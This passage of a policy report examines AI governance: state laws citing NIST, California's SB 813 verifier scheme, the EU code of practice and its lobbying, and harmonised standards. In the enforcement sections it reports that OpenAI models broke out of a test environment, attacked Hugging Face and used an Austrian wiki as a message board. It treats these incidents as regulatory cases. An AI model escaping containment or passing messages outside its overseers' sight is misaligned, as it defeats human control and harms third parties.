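The applicant also keeps her claims under older discrimination laws, which contain no defence for following NIST. The employer could offer its records as evidence of good faith, but they would also show that it had tested two characteristics and skipped a third.

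### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

Insurance regulators used a weaker legal instrument but gave outside text more practical force. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners is a private non-profit association, but its members are the public officials who regulate insurance in the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. One of its committees drafted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI and took comments on two versions from insurers and consumer representatives. The full association adopted the bulletin in December 2023.

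The bulletin asks every insurer to keep a written programme for governing its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors, and lets insurers base the programme on NIST's framework. It also lists the documents examiners may ask to see. By late 2025 about two dozen jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, had issued it. Some large states, including New York, use their own guidance.

A commissioner can issue the bulletin without a vote in the legislature, which helps explain its spread but also means that it creates no new law. It explains how the regulator reads existing statutes, such as those against unfair trade practices, and insurers may show by other means that they comply. A court therefore couldn't punish an insurer merely for lacking a written programme. But the same commissioner licenses insurers, examines them regularly and in many lines of business receives their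 rate filings, so few will want to explain why they have no programme. Regulators drafted the text themselves, so the usual worry about industry authorship applies mainly to the parts borrowed from elsewhere.

### Fathom and the idea of licensed verifiers

Frameworks do not specify who checks that a company follows them. Fathom, a non-profit think tank, wants states to license private bodies called independent verification organisations to do this. In the model that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems achieve them, and companies opt in to earn public trust and "legal clarity". The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had developed the underlying idea, which she calls regulatory markets, and wrote a paper on it in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

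*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for the legal reward, arguing that developers who accept private oversight should be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, compared AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable when a fraudster makes calls. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and he argued that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable. He also cited estimates that only about half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims.

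Ball thought his shield should probably not protect a developer from a lawsuit if its model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people, because no customer had misused the model. The shield in the California bill that Fathom sponsored was much broader.

### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would originally have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, whose certificates would have been an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. If a certified home-monitoring AI system failed to recognise a fire and a house burned down, the owners could prove that the developer had been careless and still lose their case. Nobody misused the system, so Ball's reasoning about telephones doesn't apply here.

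The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause. It also found weak checks on the certifiers, who would have audited their own independence and whose plans the attorney general could not have modified. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them. This gave Fathom an interest in the bill's outcome, though Fathom (2026) states that it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations.

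Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers opposed the bill. It changed a great deal before it passed:

| Version | Who would set the standards | Effect of certification or audit in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers, with minimum requirements from the attorney general | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
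| July 2026, as the committee proposed | A seven-member state commission | Relevant evidence, not conclusive |
| Signed September 2026 | No new state standards; an agency identifies existing ones | Relevant evidence, not conclusive |

The May 2025 presumption was fairly weak. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a party could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The owners of the burned house could have called an expert to testify that the developer never tested the system on smoke. The committee shelved that version later in May, and McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, centred on a state commission.

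Business groups then opposed the commission. When legislators had earlier considered registering AI auditors, the Chamber and TechNet objected that auditors had no common standards to follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that the Chamber now argued that seven people couldn't know enough to set such standards, while TechNet argued that California's standards would conflict with those of other states. The earlier and later objections are compatible if international bodies write the standards, as much of the industry wants. Together, they would also delay any audit requirement until those bodies finish.

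Amendments on 24 August removed the commission. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Workday and OpenAI, welcomed the removal but still opposed the bill, and recommended NIST's framework and impact assessments instead. OpenAI, however, supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### What California, Virginia and Illinois enacted

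The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an official verification organisation. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

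That sentence is poorly drafted. It makes it relevant whether an audit took place but doesn't mention the result, and the Business Software Alliance rightly complained that it is unclear who formally "identifies" a standard or when. The alliance also feared that companies would buy audits defensively. They might, if lawyers for the owners of a burned house could ask why the developer had not had one. The law forbids liability "solely" for failing to follow a standard, so lawyers could still ask.

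A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from performing audits needed to comply with state law. After Governor Newsom published a plan in November for carrying out the new AI laws, Fathom (2026) said the plan reflected many of the group's recommendations. Fathom has reason to emphasise its own influence, but it sponsored SB 813 from the start.

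The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), as Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced it, would have created a full licensing system. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, which NIST had left undefined, and the state's technology agency would have judged whether the plan was adequate. The bill had no liability shield. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the final act in April, with its Senate companion SB 384, but it contains none of this system. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) shows that it instead orders a legislative commission to study whether such a system is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. Fathom described Virginia as the first state to advance its model through legislation, which is true only if ordering a study counts as advancing it.

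Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, where such standards have existed for decades. Few exist yet for AI safety, so the first auditors will largely have to decide for themselves what the phrase requires.

### Speed and expertise against the problem of who pays

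Supporters of private verification argue that statutes go out of date while models change every few weeks, and that governments can't match the salaries AI experts can earn elsewhere. They also argue that competing verifiers could try different methods, and a state could drop the ones that failed. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, added that developers would gain predictability.

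The argument about expertise is better than the argument about speed, which California's experience doesn't support. McNerney's bill took more than a year to pass, and the state may not designate its first verifier until 2028. But expertise doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that building evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure remains very hard.

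The main objection is that developers choose and pay the organisations that check them. California lets a verifier accept market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Anthropic's draft federal bill has the same rule, and under both a strict verifier can lose its next contract. Even an evaluator that charges nothing can depend on the developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. An investigator that couldn't afford that much computing would have needed OpenAI's help or had to do a smaller investigation.

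The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen's reputation did not prevent the fraud, and its collapse came too late to protect Enron's shareholders. Pooled or public funding, which Anthropic has suggested, would address the conflict of interest more directly, as would having a public agency assign the verifier.

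A strong liability shield gives companies a good reason to join a voluntary scheme, but it takes away the claims of people who are harmed. Without one, the public keeps its rights and companies have little reason to pay for scrutiny. California eventually decided against a strong shield, so its system may attract few customers unless other laws start to require audits. Illinois avoided this dilemma by making audits compulsory without granting immunity.

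### Can a law adopt a document that doesn't exist yet?

Colorado's 2024 law, the Texas act and Montana's SB 212 all refer to the latest version of a framework, so the references also cover future editions. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's framework. If NIST removes them, the meaning of "reasonable" in Montana's law could shift.

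American constitutions give lawmaking power to legislatures, and courts limit how far legislatures can delegate it, especially to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Federal agencies that incorporate a private standard into a regulation must therefore name a particular edition, and they need a new approval to adopt the next one. State courts vary, and some read a reference to an outside standard as meaning the edition that existed when the legislature voted.

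Other courts look at why the outside document was written. In *State v. Wakeen* (1953), Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a drug law that relied on later editions of the national pharmacopoeia, because its drafters wrote it for their profession and not to exercise power over Wisconsin. That reasoning fits ISO/IEC 42001 for now, since its drafters wrote it for organisations worldwide. It would fit less well as more laws cited the standard, because companies with experts on the drafting committee would know that weakening a clause also weakened their own legal duties.

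Texas courts ask more specific questions. In a 1997 case about a foundation of cotton growers that could charge other growers for pest control, the state's supreme court asked, among other things, whether a public body reviews the private one's decisions, whether the private body has a financial interest, and whether those affected have a say. The question about financial interest would count against a technology industry consortium. But the Texas AI act uses frameworks only to help defendants, and no company has to follow one. Defendants have no reason to challenge a clause that protects them, so the attorney general is the only likely challenger.

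The same distinction matters for verifiers. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculates what carriers owe, because a federal commission keeps the final decision. By that reasoning California's signed law is fairly safe, since an audit is only evidence and a judge or jury decides the case. The March 2025 version would have been much more vulnerable to challenge, because a private certifier would have set the standard under a plan the attorney general couldn't modify, and its certificate would have ended the lawsuit.

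Legislators can keep a framework current without giving up control of it. Ohio's 2018 data security law offers companies a defence for following recognised frameworks, including NIST's on cybersecurity, and gives them a year to adapt when a framework changes. That year also gives legislators time to reject a new edition. A stricter rule would have a state agency approve each edition after public comment, but this would slow updates, and legislators turned to outside text for its speed.

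## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

American statutes that cite NIST's framework rely on an existing text, but the European Union commissioned a new one. In September 2024 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed thirteen independent experts to write a code of practice that would turn the AI Act's broad duties into specific steps. Nearly a thousand people took part in the consultation, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The companies that the code covers met separately with the experts throughout the drafting and got several of the changes they asked for.

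### What the Act requires and what signing gives a company

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

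Article 55 requires model evaluations but does not specify which tests to run, how often, or who should run them. Article 56 left such details to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission has also promised that its checks on signatories will concentrate on whether they keep to the code. Under the Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently, so they have a continuing say in how their own commitments are interpreted.

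Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a company that has not signed the code must show that its own methods are as effective as the code's. They add that American courts might treat a refusal to sign as evidence of negligence. This seems less certain, because a company that took equivalent precautions without signing would have a good defense.

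Nemitz and Oueslati also urged the Commission to consider giving the code general validity even if the big companies refused to sign, because that would have made it the official benchmark for everyone. The Commission's power to do this has since been repealed. The Commission had still not decided whether to use it when the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked in February 2026 how it would decide.

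### Ten months of drafting

The thirteen experts served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal risk management. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

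| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites organisations and experts to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary, online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
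| 1 August 2025 | Commission confirms that the code is adequate |

Each drafting round followed much the same pattern. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment in working group meetings or in writing. After the second draft, for example, the working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025, the model providers had their own workshops with the chairs a week later, and a summary plenary followed on 27 January. The chairs also met national government representatives. The Commission justified the separate workshops by calling the providers the "main addressees" of the code.

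The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. The final code has twelve commitments in total, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to the most advanced models. The smaller number of commitments is weak evidence of how strict the code is, because the chairs merged some of them.

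### Who asked for which changes

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, and its German partner LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* compares the code's second and third drafts with confidential papers that companies had given to national governments.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
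|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" | Not one of the four named risks, but part of a broader review |
| Training datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk, and a ban in the terms of use | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

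The second draft of the code divided risks into systemic ones, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and a weaker category that providers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination into the weaker category, and the third draft made that change.

A vendor might, for example, build software on a large language model to rank job applicants, and the model might give lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. The code's second draft would have required the model's maker to look for this kind of bias if it could cause illegal discrimination on a large scale. The third draft would have required this only if the maker could reasonably foresee the bias and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The vendor will also have duties under the Act's rules on high-risk systems,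 but those rules do not apply to hiring until December 2027.

Google and Microsoft had a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models discriminate too. But the definition also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that count, and a bias in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products, so the chairs could have adopted either reading.

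The final code names four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they judge to be systemic. This gives discrimination a firmer place than it had in the third draft, but providers still make the initial judgment about whether it is a systemic risk.

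**Copyright.** A representative of a non-profit group told the investigators that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making a company show that its data was lawful before anyone had accused it of infringement.

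The second draft of the code would have made model companies check datasets they obtained from others for copyright problems. The third draft asked them to make reasonable efforts to find out about the contents. The final code drops the measure, and its rule against taking material from piracy sites covers only a company's own web crawling. A novelist whose book is in a pirated dataset that a company obtained from someone else can still sue for infringement, but she must first discover that the company used her book. The European Writers' Council wanted companies to list every title they had used, but the code does not require this.

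The companies gained less in the rules on model output. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a change from a prohibition to mere "reasonable efforts", but leaves out that the third draft still called for providers to ban infringing uses in their terms and conditions. The final code kept this ban and replaced "reasonable efforts" with a commitment to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards.

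The third draft would have required providers of the most advanced models to obtain an independent outside evaluation before release. Technology companies resisted this too, although the investigators do not identify which ones. The final code keeps the requirement with two main exceptions. A provider can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early enough and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter a good deal while few qualified evaluators exist. Even with these exceptions, the code includes an outside evaluation requirement, which California's legislators removed from SB 53.

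### How far the lobbying evidence goes

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Much of their evidence concerns access to the workshops for model providers. Nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but about 350 of them could not attend these workshops. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up almost half of those on the reported list for the workshops. Insiders said the excluded organisations never received the minutes the AI Office had promised.

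Rights groups and authors had to make do with large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a website where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said they could only react to other speakers with emojis. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

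Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. This is hard to accept because the Commission's own timetable lists a fourth round of provider workshops in March 2025. A better defence is that the providers know how their models work and would have to carry out whatever the code required. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the plenaries, but numbers counted for little there.

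The evidence that lobbying changed the text is good but incomplete. Two companies asked for a specific change, and it appeared in the next draft. Google's list of amendments in Hawaii is the same kind of evidence. But the investigators quote none of the chairs, and nobody has publicly explained why the chairs moved discrimination. They may have found the legal argument convincing. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or drew on a common source, such as a trade association's paper, but not that the chairs copied it.

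Both groups also campaign against corporate lobbying. They relied partly on anonymous sources and chose provisions on which industry had got its way. They finished before the final code appeared, so they could not report that it restored some of the weight given to discrimination and kept outside evaluation.

Events between March and July 2025 are harder to trace because the chairs worked on the final version in private. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June that the Commission had given leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had just retired as a director at the Commission and probably knew people involved, but he and Oueslati cite no documents. If they are right, this access gave the companies a more serious advantage than the workshops did, since nobody else could object to changes they hadn't seen.

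The companies' strongest bargaining tool was that they could ask for concessions in return for signing the code. Commission officials wanted major companies to sign, partly to show that European rules did not stifle innovation and partly to calm relations with President Trump's administration, which had criticised the EU's digital laws. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative told the investigators. The Commission could have reduced the pressure to make concessions by announcing early that it would make the code generally valid regardless of who signed.

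### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had links to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French businesses adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can contribute to its research priorities.

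Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, after the Commission failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). They argued that EU rules required the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and summarised written comments. Someone who summarises comments from hundreds of organisations can influence which ones the chairs notice. But the complainants had no example of a biased summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

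Earlier complaints of this kind had some effect. In 2020 the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before hiring the asset manager BlackRock for a study of banking rules (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). In another case, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because the result might look biased (European Ombudsman, 2023). The complaint about the code came when the drafting was almost over, so ending the contract would have changed little.

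No ruling on the consultants seems to have followed. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists the three AI inquiries under way in 2026, none of which concerned the consultants.

### Did the code go further than the law?

Companies complained throughout that the drafts demanded more than the AI Act did. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft made the same point to national governments. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission, calling the code too burdensome.

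Martin Ebers, a law professor, argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that the Commission would have exceeded its powers by approving the third draft of the code as it stood. He pointed out that the Act requires providers to test their models but not to hire outside evaluators, and that neither the Act nor EU copyright law requires them to investigate how someone else collected a dataset. A code that explains legal duties should not create new ones, and the Commission could approve this one only through an implementing act, a type of measure that may "neither amend nor supplement" the law it implements.

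He also criticised the procedure. Detailed rules govern how European bodies write harmonised standards, but Article 56 contains few rules for writing a code. He objected that academics, many with no legal training, led the work without input from the European Parliament or oversight by member states. This objection is overstated, since the chairs met national representatives during the drafting, and the Parliament invited the chairs to discuss the code in December 2024.

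His point about copyright seems right, and the final code dropped the measure on other people's datasets. He is less convincing on outside evaluators, because the Act's introductory text mentions independent external testing, where appropriate, as one way to test a model. He also assumed that approval would give companies that followed the code a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, only harmonised standards give that presumption, and the Commission never needed an implementing act to accept the code as a voluntary tool. Companies could decline to sign if they thought a measure went beyond the law.

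That freedom is narrower in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". The Act requires a company that hasn't signed to comply with the Act, not with the code's chapters. If the AI Office measures every company against the code, Ebers's worry still applies, even though the power he was worried about no longer exists.

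### All or nothing

The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member-state representatives, confirmed the code on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. They had three weeks to assess it. If they had rejected it, companies would have had no agreed way to comply, and the Commission would have had to write common rules from scratch.

A complaint from a member of the European Parliament exposed a weakness in this arrangement. The Act requires providers to keep information on how much energy their models use, including during development, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed. The Ombudswoman closed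 the inquiry in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

A code cannot repeal a statutory duty, so a provider that lacks the energy figures may still be breaking the law. But only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. The drafters could therefore, in practice, relax a duty that Parliament and the member states had enacted.

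### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. Some small firms had left the list, including Accexible, which was still on it in April.

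Meta refused to sign the code. In February 2025, five months before the text was final, its chief lobbyist announced that the company would not sign the code as it then stood. In July he said that the final version created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The early announcement suggests that Meta's objection did not depend much on the details, though the company may also have hoped to influence them. Apple was reportedly invited to the provider workshops but has not signed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

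xAI, as the first section explained, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice fits the investigators' finding that companies resisted the copyright rules more than outside evaluation. Google and Microsoft had also objected to the copyright rules, yet they signed all three chapters, so their warnings that the code would stifle innovation deserve some scepticism. By the time they signed, though, the drafters had met several of their objections.

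### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents, test models or have others test them, and order a provider to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can withdraw a model from the European market. Before giving such an order, it will normally hold a dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models.

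On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, and a company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. This is an early sign that cooperation brings lighter treatment, as the Commission had promised, but it does not show whether this comes from signing the code or from talking to officials.

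Incidents involving signatories were a harder test. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and the Commission said the company had filed an incident report.

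A spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Act requires only a report "without undue delay", while the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether agents that leave messages on someone else's wiki have caused such a breach, but the attack on Hugging Face looks like one.

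It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, but the code's safety chapter commits signatories to managing risks throughout a model's life, including its development. The code may well go further than the Act here, as companies had complained, which makes it useful in such cases. However, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but probably not for breaking a promise that the Act did not require.

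The Commission has so far relied on questioning companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement, including fines if necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An evaluation unit of 36 people will struggle to do so for every advanced model.

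Under the Commission's draft rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### The code on labelling AI-generated content

A second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, followed much the same procedure. The AI Office again appointed independent experts as chairs, invited interested organisations to take part, and published drafts for comment. This time there were two working groups, one for companies that make generative AI and one for organisations that publish what it produces.

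The code supports the Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated images, audio, video and text, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), compared with about two dozen for the code on general-purpose models. Far more organisations publish AI-generated content than train large models, so the larger number does not show that this code is better or weaker.

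## European technical standards under the AI Act

The Commission appointed independent experts to write its two codes and published their drafts. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, it turned to two private associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Commission asked the two associations to work out what these requirements mean in practice.

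Since 1985, the EU has set product safety requirements in law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as it does for toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards to demonstrate respect for fundamental rights, according to two French academics cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

### From request to presumption of conformity

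The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025. The Commission left out ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, reportedly because officials thought American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there. The other two, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

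Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. They draft in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudswoman in February 2026 that seven of its officials attended as observers. The officials explain the law and point out problems but do not draft or vote.

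The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, has gone through the whole process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of its adoption and legal effect.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Started over a year late |
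| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | Opened 30 October 2025 |
| Vote and adoption | National members of CEN and CENELEC | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment | AI Office, with the Commission's research centre | Between July and October 2026 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | In force 14 October 2026 |

The Commission used to hire outside consultants, including EY, to assess standards, but it is assessing the AI standards itself. It can refuse to cite a standard, though it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

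Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden is then on public authorities to prove that the product breaks the rules. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own products. A vendor of hiring software can therefore follow the standards, check its own work and sell the product.

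EN 18286 covers only one of the Act's duties. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, meaning a company's internal procedures for building, testing and monitoring its AI. A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a biased product. The standards on risk management and bias, which address that problem more directly, were unfinished when EN 18286 came out in July.

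### How much bias is acceptable

Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor of hiring software to reduce the software's risks to an "acceptable" level. Article 10 requires the vendor to check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Neither article sets a limit on how much risk or bias may remain.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the software, and 200 of the men and 140 of the women are qualified. The software shortlists half of the qualified people of each sex, 100 men and 70 women, so by that measure it treats the sexes equally. But it has shortlisted 10 per cent of all the men and only 7 per cent of all the women. That fails a rule of thumb used by American agencies, under which one group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. EU discrimination law has no such threshold. A court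 asks whether a practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it.

A standard could set one measure and a maximum gap, so that a technical committee decides how much inequality is acceptable. It could also let the vendor make that decision by choosing a measure, testing the software regularly and recording why it considers the gap acceptable. Standards bodies usually prefer the second approach, which regulates the process. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said a company could "tick all the boxes" while the harm remained.

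The Commission's checklist for assessing standards is of little help here. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should not interpret the law. A fixed limit on the gap between men and women would interpret the word "acceptable", but without a limit, the vendor would have a choice that could well be arbitrary.

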